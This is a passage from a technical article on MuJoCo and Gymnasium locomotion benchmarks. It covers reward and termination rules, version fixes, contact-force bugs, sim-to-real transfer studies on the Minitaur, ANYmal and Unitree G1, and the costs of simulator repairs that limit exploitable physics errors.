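The contact cost is the only term that directly discourages hard impacts, such as the launches described earlier, and three of the five bodies don't have one. The Ant's version is weak because the formula limits each force to ±1 before squaring it. A 911-gram Ant standing still puts about 2.2 newtons on each foot, which is already over the limit, so the vertical force of a violent stamp is penalized no more than that of standing. With 78 force and torque values in the sum, the penalty can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points per episode.

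The Humanoid's contact cost can grow larger. A force of 1,000 newtons subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each step it lasts, which is still a small loss if the impact carries the body even a few centimetres further forward. The Farama Foundation describes the cap on this cost in two ways. In the formula, the cap of 10 applies to F² before it is multiplied by the weight, which would limit the cost to a negligible 0.000005 per step. In the list of settings, the cap applies to the finished cost, which seems the more likely intention.

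### What the fall rules allow

HalfCheetah has no fall rule, which is why the cheetah in Irpan's video could keep earning reward on its back.

Hopper has the strictest posture rule, which ends the episode if the torso leans more than about 11 degrees. But there is no maximum height, so if an engine error throws the Hopper into the air, it can keep earning reward as long as it stays upright. The ±100 limit on the other state values would end the episode if the simulation diverged, but a launch at 5 metres per second is far too slow to trigger it.

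Walker2d can lean up to 57 degrees in either direction, which allows a gait that looks like a continuous fall. Its 2-metre height limit would prevent a high launch.

For Ant and Humanoid, the termination rule checks the torso's height but not its orientation. An upside-down Ant counts as healthy if its torso stays at a height of at least 20 centimetres. A Humanoid can twist, face backwards or fling out its arms without ending the episode, and its torso can sink from its starting height of 1.4 metres to 1.0 metre. Forward reward comes only from movement in the positive x direction, whichever way the body faces.

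Designers can tighten these limits. In an example with a model of ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, the Farama Foundation permits heights between 0.48 and 0.68 metres. That range is 20 centimetres wide, compared with 80 for the default Ant, so it would rule out many bouncing gaits, but it could also rule out a good gallop.

The DeepMind Control Suite keeps rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and its locomotion episodes always run to the end. If an engine error throws a body forward at 20 metres per second, the controller can therefore earn at most 1 point per step, compared with 20 in HalfCheetah before the torque penalty.

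Fixed-length episodes also prevent a body from gaining or losing reward by changing how long the episode lasts. In the Gymnasium tasks that end an episode when the body falls, a fall forfeits every later reward, so a policy may learn to avoid falling before it learns to move. Without that rule, the training data can fill up with failed attempts, as in the DeepMimic example. Bounded rewards don't guarantee a natural gait, because an odd posture may still earn the maximum reward.

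### How much of a Humanoid's score is running?

As noted earlier, a Humanoid that stays up for a whole episode and scores 6,000 earns only about 1,000 of those points by moving. Ignoring the costs, its average speed is

1,000 / (1.25 × 1,000) = 0.8 metres per second

At that speed it covers 12 metres in the 15-second episode. Even with the largest possible control cost, the average speed would be only about 1 metre per second. The documentation describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, but a slow walk is enough for a return of 6,000.

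A much faster Humanoid can get the same return. If it runs at 5.6 metres per second and falls after 500 steps, it receives 2,500 from the bonus and 3,500 from moving. It covers 42 metres, more than three times as far as the slower one. A reader needs the episode length or the separate reward terms, as well as the return, to tell the two policies apart.

A similar calculation shows why Mania and colleagues trained without the bonus. Suppose one Humanoid stands still for the whole episode while another lunges three metres and falls after 100 steps. With the bonus, standing scores about 5,000 and the lunge about 750, but without it they score zero and about 250. Random search compares the returns of whole episodes, so removing the bonus makes the lunge the better starting point.

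Removing the bonus made learning harder for a different algorithm. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne trained policies with TD3, which uses one neural network to predict long-term reward and another to choose commands that raise the prediction. They used Bullet's versions of the standard bodies and averaged 10 runs for each setting. Bullet's reward has a similar structure but also penalises unnecessary collisions and moving a joint close to its limit.

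Walker2D policies were trained with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then all tested without the bonus so that their scores were comparable. Policies trained with the default bonus of 1 scored much higher than the others. Those trained with no bonus learned to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never took a step.

The results differ partly because random search scores whole episodes, whereas TD3 learns from individual steps and can learn early which states lead to a fall. The bodies and engines also differed, so we can't conclude that survival bonuses are generally good or bad for learning. But the failure with a bonus of 5 does show that a designer can make standing still an optimum by changing one number, without changing the physics.

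The type of motor command can make this trap worse. Many robot controllers output target joint angles, and a lower-level controller converts them into torques with

τ = −k_p (q − q̄) − k_d q̇

where q is the joint angle, q̄ is its target, q̇ is the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are constants that the designer chooses. To stand still, the policy only has to output the same suitable targets at every step, and the survival bonus rewards it for doing so. *Learning to Locomote* reports that training with target angles got stuck more easily than training with torques, especially on Walker2D. The remedy was to train from more varied starting poses for the first 180,000 interactions and then return to the default start. The policies could then learn a basic gait, although the final scores were sometimes lower than with torques.

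### Time limits, command rate and starting poses

Every standard episode stops after 1,000 steps, even if the body is running well. TD3 has to treat this differently from a fall. For each step, it trains its prediction towards the target

y = r + γ I Q

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, Q is the predicted value of the next state, and I is 0 if the task has ended and 1 otherwise.

Suppose a HalfCheetah earns 6 points per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The long-term value of continuing is 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the target for the last step is 6. The cheetah's observations don't include the elapsed time, so the algorithm receives targets of 600 and 6 for what looks like the same state.

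The fix is to keep I at 1 when time runs out, which is possible because Gym flags the two cases separately. In *Learning to Locomote*, this improved the results significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the time limit more often. The experiment tested only the handling of time limits, not the effect of a fall rule. Still, it means that a poor gait can come from mishandling time limits in training, even when the reward and the engine are fine.

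The researchers also varied how long the policy had to hold each command. Hopper and Walker2D learned best with a new command every interval, the base rate of 60 per second. Ant did best when it held each command for two intervals, and Humanoid for three or four. HalfCheetah was not particularly sensitive to the change.

Holding commands for longer should reduce rapid jitter, since the policy can't reverse its torques as often, but it would apparently reduce performance for Hopper and Walker2D. Some of that reduction may come from fewer network updates. The algorithm in the experiment updated its networks once per command, so a policy that held each command for four intervals received a quarter as many updates over the same simulated time.

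The benchmarks also start every episode in nearly the same pose. To test how much policies rely on this, the researchers drew each starting joint angle from a fraction κ of the joint's permitted range. They then compared policies trained on this spread of poses with policies trained on the narrow default.

| Body | κ in the test | Return if trained on the same spread | Return if trained on the narrow default |
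|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |

The Walker2D policy scored 2,459 from the default start. Setting κ to 0.3 reduced that return by about three-quarters, whereas training on the wider spread reduced it by only 4%. Some of the most extreme poses may be impossible to recover from, since even the policy trained on them scored just 585. HalfCheetah was much less affected. The researchers suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable once they have dropped to the ground, so different starting poses quickly lead to similar states.

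### Versions 0 to 5

The formulas above have been revised several times. The Farama Foundation describes their history in its announcement of version 5, and the documentation for each body lists the changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2016 | first release |
| 1 | soon after | corrected configuration errors and raised the limit to 1,000 steps for the robot tasks |
| 2 | 2018 | used a newer Python interface to MuJoCo |
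| 3 | 2018 | let users change reward weights and other settings |
| 4 | about 2022 | moved to MuJoCo's official Python interface and removed some of those options |
| 5 | October 2024 | corrected several reward and model errors and restored the options |

Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* record that versions 2 and 3 moved to a separate package in June 2025. The notes run to April 2026 and list no successor to version 5.

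### Contact forces that read zero

Some version 2 and 3 results for Ant and Humanoid depend on which version of MuJoCo the researchers had installed. In the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user reported that the contact forces, which make up 84 of the Ant's 111 observed numbers, were always zero. Some should have been positive because the Ant was touching the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid and traced it to MuJoCo 2.0.

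The fault removed information from the policy and the contact cost from the reward. Under the current weights, the Ant's contact cost can't exceed 39 points per episode, so the missing information probably mattered more than the missing penalty. For Humanoid, the missing penalty could have made a larger difference in a hard landing.

A Gym developer proposed staying with the older engine. One user worried that the fault might have led a series of papers to rank two algorithms in the wrong order. Another replied that comparing results from different engine versions was pointless, but that comparisons made entirely on MuJoCo 2.0 should be as valid as any others. That seems right for judging which algorithm did better on the faulty task, but the ranking might not hold on the intended task.

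Nobody in that thread posted a training comparison. *Learning to Locomote* offers some indirect evidence from Bullet, where the policy normally receives a yes-or-no contact signal for each foot. Removing those signals lowered the Ant's final return but did not change the final returns of Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. MuJoCo supplies forces and torques instead, so the effect could differ in size there.

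In GitHub's *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user said that replacement code had given the same rewards as the older engine for the same states. The user warned that this was no guarantee and recommended using the exact software versions used in any paper being compared. The Farama Foundation also recommends a version of the old Python interface below 2.0 for results that include contact forces.

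### What version 5 repaired

The corrections in version 5 affect different bodies:

| Fault | Body | Versions with the fault | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unequal friction on the two feet | Walker2d | 2 to 4 | both feet set to 1.9 |
| survival bonus given even when unhealthy | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | before 5 | bonus only when healthy |
| contact cost always zero | Humanoid | 4 | cost restored with version 3 defaults |
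| contact cost left out by default | Ant | 4 | cost always included |

In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so under the same load the left foot could resist about twice as much sideways force before it slipped. The Farama Foundation notes that in version 5 the right foot slides less and needs more force to move.

Before version 5, a Walker2d that pushed mainly with its left leg and let its right foot slide may have found a good solution for a body with unequal foot friction. In that case, the physics engine computed the friction correctly, and learning did not necessarily get stuck. Retraining the policy with equal friction is therefore a useful first step in diagnosing an asymmetric gait from those earlier versions.

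**Survival bonus.** By default, an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so this fault added only one extra bonus per fall, worth 5 points for Humanoid and 1 point for the other three. The announcement says the correction sped up learning but gives no figure.

Before this small correction, a step that ended in a fall earned the same immediate bonus as a safe step, and the algorithm could distinguish them only by predicting later rewards. Those predictions are poor early in training, so an immediate difference of 5 points could help.

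In version 4, the Humanoid received no penalty for hitting the ground hard, regardless of the contact cost weight listed in the documentation. The Ant also had no contact cost by default in version 4, but users could switch it on. The same option controlled whether the policy could sense contact forces, so we can't tell which of the two caused a change in training performance between versions 4 and 5.

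According to the announcement, training with PPO became 5–7% faster after version 5 removed observations that were always zero from Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. This speedup is separate from the reward corrections and doesn't show that any of them improved the gaits.

Version 5 also reports the individual reward terms for Hopper and Walker2d, so it is easy to separate the survival bonus from the reward for moving. For Ant, it corrects a log entry that sometimes listed the contact cost as the control cost. A breakdown of an older Ant score may therefore be wrong even if the total is right.

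### Which scores can be compared?

The Farama Foundation gives guidance on comparing training results across versions, which amounts to the following for the five bodies:

| Body | Versions 2 and 3 | Versions 3 and 4 | Versions 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | yes | yes | yes |
| Hopper | yes | yes | no |
| Walker2d | yes | yes | no |
| Ant | yes | no | no |
| Humanoid | yes | no | no |

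The comparison between versions 2 and 3 holds only if both use the same settings. Tasks with the same version number can also differ. The Humanoid model changed slightly in Gym release 0.21, and according to the documentation, results from before and after that release are not comparable.

HalfCheetah is the only one of the five whose results remain comparable from version 2 to version 5. It has no survival bonus, fall rule or contact cost, so most of the corrections did not apply to it. For the same reason, the revisions did not stop the cheetah from earning reward on its back.

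An engine update can also change a task whose version number stays the same. In MuJoCo 3 and later, the block in Pusher, a robot-arm task, was lighter than air, so the developers disabled version 4 of the task for those releases. For the running bodies, the documentation mentions only slight differences caused by the order of floating-point operations. Reproducing a particular gait exactly still requires the same MuJoCo release and random seed.

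## Why do such gaits fail on real robots?

A policy trained in simulation usually does worse on a physical robot. The robot's motors, sensors and floor all differ from their simulated versions, which would cause problems for any controller. Training makes this worse because it optimises for simulated return, which favours movements that score higher in simulation than they would on the robot.

### Training selects overrated gaits

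The simulated return of a gait is its real return plus an error. Suppose a robot could learn either of these two gaits:

| Gait | Return on the robot | Simulator's error | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop | 2,000 | +100 | 2,100 |
| Skim | 500 | +2,000 | 2,500 |

Training uses only the last column, so it favors the skim. On the robot, the skim's return drops from 2,500 to 500, which is 1,500 less than the hop would have earned. The simulator was almost right about the hop, but that doesn't help once training has moved away from that gait.

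Choosing the gait with the highest simulated return can cause a gap between simulated and real returns, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 100 gaits would all earn 2,000 on the robot, and the simulator adds a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200. The top-scoring gait will earn about 2,500 in simulation on average, but only 2,000 on the robot. If the real returns also vary around 2,000 with a standard deviation of 200, the top-scoring gait averages about 2,710 in simulation and 2,355 on the robot, so half of its simulated lead over the average gait is simulator error.

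Reinforcement learning can do worse than this, because each update moves the policy towards a higher simulated return rather than choosing from a fixed list. Over millions of steps, training can enlarge a small error.

Training also discards gaits that the simulator underrates. These mistakes are harder to notice, since few people would try a gait on a robot after it scored badly in simulation.

### What simple simulators leave out

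The standard benchmark bodies have ideal motors that deliver the commanded torque immediately. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, needed a more realistic model for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They started from the equation for an electric motor,

τ = K(V − K q̇)/R

where τ is the torque, V is the supplied voltage, q̇ is the motor's speed, R is its electrical resistance and K is a constant of the motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so less torque is available at high speed. At high currents, a real motor also produces less torque than this equation predicts.

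Motors have limited bandwidth, so they can't follow commands that change too quickly. The electronics take time to change the current, and any spring between the motor and the joint has to stretch before it passes on the torque.

Delay is a separate problem. By default, Bullet applies commands and returns sensor readings without delay. On a real robot, the policy acts on sensor readings that are several milliseconds old, and its commands take more time to reach the motors.

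Simulated sensors are often perfect as well. Tan and colleagues withheld the Minitaur's compass heading from the policy because the measurement drifts quickly, and they left out motor speeds because they can be noisy. The type of noise also matters. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* found that controllers transferred better when they were evolved with a noise model that lets errors in different sensor readings be correlated than with a standard one.

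Friction varies from floor to floor. Tan and colleagues give a typical friction coefficient of 0.5 to 1.25 for the Minitaur's rubber feet on various carpets. Walker2d's feet have a coefficient of 1.9, which is above that range, so a gait that pushes hard sideways could work in simulation but slip on a real floor.

Real robots also have parts that flex. The quadruped ANYmal has a spring in each of its 12 motor units. The humanoid Unitree G1 moves its ankles through a mechanical linkage that *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes as hard to model by conventional methods. A simulator that treats these parts as rigid gets the timing and size of the torque wrong.

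Impacts magnify all these errors. If a foot lands a few milliseconds late, the leg may push when it should be swinging, and the body starts the next step at a different tilt. Tan and colleagues argue that this is why the reality gap is so large in locomotion, where the feet constantly make and break contact. Errors in the contact model add to the problem.

### Why vibration is especially exposed

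To swing a joint back and forth with amplitude A at frequency f, a motor has to reach a peak speed of 2πfA and a peak acceleration of (2πf)²A. Compare an ordinary stride with a vibration:

| Movement | Amplitude | Frequency | Peak speed | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 0.5 radians | 2 Hz | 6.3 rad/s | 79 rad/s² |
| Vibration | 0.05 radians | 20 Hz | 6.3 rad/s | 790 rad/s² |

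The vibration moves the joint a tenth as far but needs ten times the torque to accelerate the same limb. If the motor can't supply that torque, the vibration shrinks or disappears, and the robot loses any forward movement that depended on it.

Delay affects fast movements more because it takes up a larger share of each cycle. Suppose the policy tries to damp a wobble by applying a torque against the measured speed, −kv, and the torque arrives d seconds late. If the wobble has peak speed U, the average power that the torque adds to it is

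−½ k U² cos(2πfd)

With a delay of 17 milliseconds, damping still removes energy from a 2 Hz wobble at 98% of the rate it would without delay. Above about 15 Hz, the damping torque adds energy to the wobble instead. At 20 Hz, it adds energy at about half the rate it would remove it without delay.

Delay can change the rhythm of a vibration produced by the benchmark policies. These policies have no clock and usually no memory, so they have to produce any rhythm by reacting to the body's movements. If a fixed rhythm drove the vibration instead, a constant delay would do little harm, since every command would arrive late by the same amount.

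No one appears to have built one of the standard bodies and tried a vibrating gait on it, so this argument rests on the mechanics and on related cases, such as the robotic fish mentioned earlier, whose motor couldn't reproduce a rapid flutter.

### The Minitaur experiments

The Minitaur has eight motors, two per leg, and its legs swing only forwards and backwards. Tan and colleagues, including Bullet's main developer, Erwin Coumans, trained its policies in PyBullet with PPO. The reward was the distance travelled minus a small penalty for energy use. An episode ended after 1,000 steps (about six seconds) or when the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians.

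In the original simulation, the policy learned a slow walk. The real robot fell to the ground immediately.

Tan and colleagues traced the problem partly to Bullet's built-in position control. At each step, Bullet computes the torque that will satisfy the motor's target equation at the end of the step. A real motor controller can only use the current angle and speed, so settings that are stable in Bullet may make the robot oscillate. The built-in motor also seemed to damp movement too strongly, which would explain why training produced a slow walk.

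"Sim-to-Real: Learning Agile Locomotion for Quadruped Robots" replaced the simulator's default motor model with the electric motor equation, but the real robot often sank or couldn't lift its feet while the same controller worked in simulation. The equation overestimated torque at high current, so the paper added a curve made of straight segments that flattens as the current rises. The simulated and real movements then agreed in a test in which a single motor followed a sine wave.

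Researchers measured the delay by sending the motor a brief spike of power and timing how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the small controller that drives the motors and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that runs the policy. They reproduced the delay in simulation by storing sensor readings and giving the policy old ones.

After these changes, most training runs produced a gallop. The robot must already have been physically capable of galloping, but the gallop apparently performed worse in the original simulator than it would have on the robot, so training never produced it. A few runs produced other gaits, including some uncommon in four-legged animals.

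Tan and colleagues also trained a trot by giving the policy a simple leg rhythm to adjust. The rhythm alone made the real robot lose its balance and sit down on its back legs. Both learned gaits worked on the robot without further training:

| Gait | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Power on the robot | Power of a hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop | 1.34 m/s | 1.18 m/s | 189 W | 290 W |
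| Trot | 0.50 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 72 W | 93 W |

The gallop was 12% slower on the robot than in simulation, but the trot was 20% faster. Selecting controllers by their simulated return makes overestimates of their performance more likely, but not every measurement has to be an overestimate, and speed was only part of the return.

Tan and colleagues' most informative experiment compared three groups of trotting policies. The first trained in the original simulation, the second in the same simulation with random pushes, and the third in the improved simulation with random pushes. In each experiment, they trained 100 policies with different settings and random seeds, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns from each group three times each on the robot. All the chosen policies did well in simulation. On the robot, the first two groups did badly, while the third did about as well as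 in simulation.

Choosing the top three policies by simulated return tends to inflate the gap between simulated and real performance. But every group was selected this way, so the selection can't explain why only the third group transferred. The better simulator had less error for the selection to favor. Tan and colleagues found that they needed both the motor model and the delay, since policies trained with either one missing didn't work on the robot.

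These failures are weak evidence of physics exploits. A slow walk is an ordinary gait, and there is no sign that it drew energy from a contact error. Bullet simulated a robot with unrealistically good motors and no delay. A smaller physics step would not have corrected either inaccuracy, so the walk could have passed the rerun test and still failed on the real robot.

### Learning a motor model from data

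An equation works well for modeling the Minitaur's motors because they drive the legs directly. ANYmal's motors are harder to model because of its springs, and an earlier equation-based model of those motors had nearly 100 parameters.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, therefore trained a small neural network to predict the torque at each joint. Its inputs are the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and actual angle, each taken at the current moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier. The past values let the network account for delays and for internal states that the robot can't measure directly, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring.

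To collect data, the researchers moved the robot's feet in sine waves at 1 to 25 Hz while pushing it by hand. Four minutes yielded more than a million samples because all 12 joints produced data at the same time. Without the wide range of frequencies, the network caused unnatural oscillations during policy training, which suggests that a motor model can itself cause vibrating gaits.

The table compares the network with an ideal motor that delivers any torque at once. ANYmal's maximum torque is 40 newton metres.

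| Test movements | Average error of the network | Average error of the ideal motor |
|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave data held back from training | 0.74 Nm | 3.55 Nm |
| Movements of trained policies | 0.97 Nm | 5.74 Nm |

Both models were less accurate on the trained policies' movements, which matter most, than on those of a foot following a sine wave. Some of the network's added error could come from policies learning to exploit its mistakes, since they had trained on its predictions. But the ideal motor's error grew more, even though those policies had never trained with it, so most of the increase probably comes from the difference in movement.

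Hwangbo and colleagues then trained policies by the same procedure with three motor models: the network, the ideal motor and an equation-based model that they had tuned for more than a week. With policies from the last two, the robot couldn't take a single step without falling, and its limbs shook violently. The researchers think the models probably didn't account properly for the delays. That explanation fits the calculation above, in which a late damping torque adds energy to a fast wobble, but they didn't test delay on its own.

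With the network, a policy trained for speed reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, which beat ANYmal's previous record by 25%. The policy used all the torque and joint speed the hardware allowed. Its gait had long flight phases of unequal length, which are uncommon in nature. An odd-looking gait can therefore transfer well, even near the limits of the hardware, if the simulator models those limits correctly.

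### The trade-off between performance and transfer

A designer who can't improve the simulator can still change the search criteria. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a search method that accounts for the simulator's limits. A function estimates how well each candidate solution will transfer to the robot, based on a description of that solution.

In the earlier example, such a function might give the skim a low score because the foot spends so much time in fast, shallow contact. The search could then select the hop, even though its simulated return is 400 points lower. The designer accepts the lower return for a better chance that the gait works on a real robot.

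Tan and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off for the Minitaur robot by training policies with and without randomized physics and testing them in many altered simulations. The policies trained with randomized physics had a lower average return, but their returns varied less. When the researchers changed only the body's inertia, the policy trained without randomization had the higher peak return, but it could lose much of that return when the inertia differed from its training value.

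The choice of sensor inputs involved a similar trade-off. One group of policies received four numbers about the body's tilt and rotation, and another also received the eight motor angles. Adding the motor angles raised the return in simulation but lowered it on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that with 12 inputs, the robot more often encounters combinations that did not occur in training. In all nine test runs with four inputs and randomization, the robot stayed upright for the whole episode and covered more than three metres.

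This trade-off applies only as long as the simulator stays the same. With better motor models, the Minitaur learned a faster gait and ANYmal set a speed record, and both gaits worked on the real robots. Researchers who can measure their motors may not have to give up much performance to get a gait that transfers.

### What moving between engines can show

Running a policy in a second engine is much cheaper than building a robot, but it may not be an adequate substitute for a hardware test. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded from their experiments that MuJoCo is the best engine to train in for transfer to other engines, and that none of their algorithms generalized from PyBullet. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) suggests that agents trained in PyBullet may learn only to handle PyBullet, while those trained in MuJoCo can handle any similar simulation.

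The Minitaur robot is a good counterexample to the claim about PyBullet. Its policies were trained only in PyBullet, and they ran on a real robot once the simulation modeled motors and delays realistically. Also, the clearest results from Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro come from poles and pendulums, not legged robots.

*Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (2017) found that policies trained in MuJoCo did poorly in DART, and that training them further in DART gave worse results than training from scratch. But according to the paper, the DART versions of the tasks differed significantly from the MuJoCo ones, so the change of engine may not be the main cause of the poor results.

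*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) explains that DART computes forces that prevent objects from overlapping at the next step, whereas MuJoCo allows some overlap. DART is therefore useful for testing a MuJoCo gait that seems to depend on a soft floor. If the gait still works in DART, it probably doesn't need the overlap.

Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a gait will work on hardware, because two engines can share the same unrealistic assumptions. If both have ideal motors, perfect sensors and no delay, a vibrating gait may pass in both and fail on a robot. A better check would add measured delays and torque limits to the second simulation. Failure in a second engine doesn't prove that a policy would fail on a robot either, since the first engine may be more realistic.

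### How large is the gap on a humanoid?

In *ASAP*, Gao and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1 to imitate human movements, such as kicks and jumps. They measured how far the robot's body parts were from their target positions, both after transfer between simulators and on hardware.

On the hardest movements, policies trained in Isaac Gym had an average position error of 116 mm in that simulator, 148 mm in Isaac Sim and 175 mm in Genesis. In the latter two, the policies could still complete most of the movements but followed them less accurately.

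The researchers also recorded motor commands in each test simulator and replayed them in Isaac Gym without letting the policy correct for errors:

| Length of replay | Position error, Isaac Sim commands | Position error, Genesis commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 19.5 mm | 19.8 mm |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 mm | 33.1 mm |
| 1 s | 80.8 mm | 82.5 mm |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, while Genesis follows MuJoCo's rule for soft contacts. But the two columns are almost identical, so sharing an engine gave no visible advantage. Differences in the robot model or simulator settings may matter as much as the contact rule in this test.

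On the real G1, the average error was 61 mm for a kick and 159 mm for a one-legged balancing move. Gao and colleagues then retrained the policies in a simulator that they had corrected with data from the robot. The error fell by 18% to 50 mm for the kick and by 30% to 112 mm for the balancing move. At least some of the original error therefore seems to have come from the mismatch between simulation and hardware.

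Gao and colleagues say that the gap between simulation and the robot is larger than the gap between simulators. This is plausible, because the robot adds sensor noise and real motors, but their figures don't show it directly. The simulator results are averages over many movements, while the hardware results cover only two, and the paper doesn't report the simulated error for those two alone. One of them, a kick, had a smaller error on the robot than the average hard movement had in Isaac Gym.

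While the researchers were collecting data, fast movements overheated the joint motors, and two G1 robots broke. The researchers had planned to correct all 23 joints, which would have needed more than 400 recorded clips, but settled for correcting the four ankle joints with 100 clips.

These figures probably understate the gap for the gaits in the benchmarks. Gao and colleagues rewarded policies for staying close to human movement and penalized slipping feet, abrupt commands and joints near their limits. A policy rewarded mainly for speed has more freedom to find movements that work better in the simulator than on a real robot.

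## Can the simulator itself be repaired?

An engineer can remove many errors from a simulator, but most repairs make the simulation slower or less realistic, and some introduce new errors. No repair removes every error, so it matters in practice how much reward a policy could still gain by exploiting those that remain.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Error it reduces | Main cost or risk |
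|---|---|---|
| smaller physics step | time-stepping errors and late detection of contacts | computing time |
| more solver iterations | wrong forces because the solver stopped early | computing time |
| stiffer contacts | overlap | instability unless the step shrinks too |
| cap on separation speed | launches | overlaps last longer |
| simpler collision shapes | false contacts | less accurate geometry |
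| realistic motor limits | extreme forces that trigger other errors | motor measurements, sometimes harder training |

The MuJoCo documentation calls the physics step perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. Cutting HalfCheetah's step from 10 to 2 milliseconds requires five times as many steps per simulated second. Below a certain size, which depends on the model, a smaller step adds computing time without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

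Some engines have an option to subdivide a time step only when a fast body might hit something. *Integration parameters*, part of the documentation for the open-source engine Rapier, describes such an option and warns that very short subdivisions may make the simulation unstable.

More solver iterations help only if the solver would otherwise stop before finding the right forces. MuJoCo's documentation recommends a very strict stopping tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰ for the default solver, which adds little delay. But even an exact solution leaves the floor soft, because MuJoCo's contact rule is soft.

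Settings that speed up the solver can make it less reliable. Isaac Sim's *Solver Transitioning*, a guide to solver settings for the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, describes an option that runs part of the solver's search in parallel. This is faster but less stable, and it usually takes about 50% more search iterations to work well.

MuJoCo has an extra pass called NoSlip, meant to stop feet from slowly sliding. It recomputes the friction forces without softness after the main solver finishes. The combined result no longer solves a single well-defined problem, and MuJoCo's developers have seen the pass cause instabilities when many contacts interact.

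Simpler collision shapes change what the body can touch. When Newton uses MuJoCo as its solver, it replaces any hollow mesh with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that contains it. An arched foot would become a solid block, and a basket would have no room for a can.

Motor limits don't fix the engine's errors, but they restrict the forces and speeds a policy can use to trigger them. MuJoCo can limit the command, the motor's output or the total force at a joint. The standard bodies already limit the command, but they allow full torque at any joint speed. A more realistic option is the direct-current motor model that MuJoCo added in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

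### Why a stiffer floor can become unstable

A stiff contact produces a large force, and the engine holds that force constant for a whole physics step. If the step is too long, the force pushes the body past its resting point, and the next correction overshoots further.

Let r be a point mass's displacement from its resting depth and v its velocity. With MuJoCo's soft contact rule, a time constant T and a damping ratio of 1, each step of length h gives

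v_new = v − h(2v/T + r/T²)
r_new = r + h v_new

The displacement dies away only if T is greater than about 1.2h. If T and h are both 10 milliseconds, the displacement alternates in direction and eventually grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step. Lifting the mass by 0.01 mm is then enough to make it bounce off the floor after eight steps.

MuJoCo's default minimum of T = 2h avoids this, but it means that a stiffer floor needs a smaller step. The table shows the cost for the point mass from the earlier example, with the smallest time constant that the default allows:

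| Physics step | Time constant | Overlap at rest | Deepest overlap after landing at 1 m/s | Steps per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 20 ms | 0.39 mm | 10 mm | 100 |
| 5 ms | 10 ms | 0.10 mm | 5 mm | 200 |
| 2 ms | 4 ms | 0.016 mm | 2 mm | 500 |
| 1 ms | 2 ms | 0.004 mm | 1 mm | 1,000 |

Contacts can also become too stiff by accident. MuJoCo sets a contact's softness by estimating, from the model's initial pose, how easily a force there accelerates the body. For some unusual bodies, the estimate is so poor that the contact becomes almost perfectly hard and the simulation diverges. Since May 2026, users have been able to switch on an exact calculation, which takes modestly more computing time.

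In September 2026, MuJoCo introduced an integrator called "discrete" that calculates each contact's spring and damping forces from the position and speed expected at the end of the step. The calculation therefore includes the movement those forces will cause, which keeps contacts stable at any stiffness and step size.

The integrator's drawback is extra damping, which grows as the time step gets longer relative to the time constant. This damping could lower the return of gaits that depend on a realistic springy landing as well as those that exploit an error. The developers describe the integrator as new and subject to change.

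### An energy repair that added energy

MuJoCo 3.7.0, released in April 2026, changed how the engine computes the rotation of free bodies, which are loose objects with no jointed parts. A spinning object with no outside torque on it now kept its kinetic energy almost exactly. But the method treated outside forces as constant during each step, so objects could gain energy when they touched something or moved through a fluid.

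The developers restricted the method in May and replaced it in July. According to the changelog, spinning objects no longer gain energy, but tumbling ones now lose a little.

HalfCheetah and the other standard bodies have joints, so this fault didn't affect their own rotation. It is still a warning for locomotion, because the method conserved energy in empty space but failed when there were contacts.

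### The Control Suite's design rule

Tassa and colleagues ran learning algorithms on every task in the DeepMind Control Suite and revised the design. Their rule was to keep revising a task until they judged the physics "stable and non-exploitable" and at least one algorithm solved the task correctly. They put tasks that no algorithm solved in a separate set outside the main benchmark.

They compare this with Atari games, which people had tested for more than ten person-years. People can't solve continuous control tasks by hand, so learning algorithms had to do the testing.

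Training a controller is a better test for exploits than simulating random movements, because training steers the controller toward errors that raise the return. But it can miss a rare exploit. If one training run in 100 finds the exploit, 20 runs have an 82% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it at least once takes about 300 runs.

The result also depends on the reward. The Control Suite's Cheetah gets no extra reward for running faster than 10 metres per second. If another researcher removes that limit, exploiting a physics error that didn't increase the reward before may now do so. The check provides even less evidence for the tasks that no algorithm solved, since an algorithm that can't find the intended solution may not find an exploit either.

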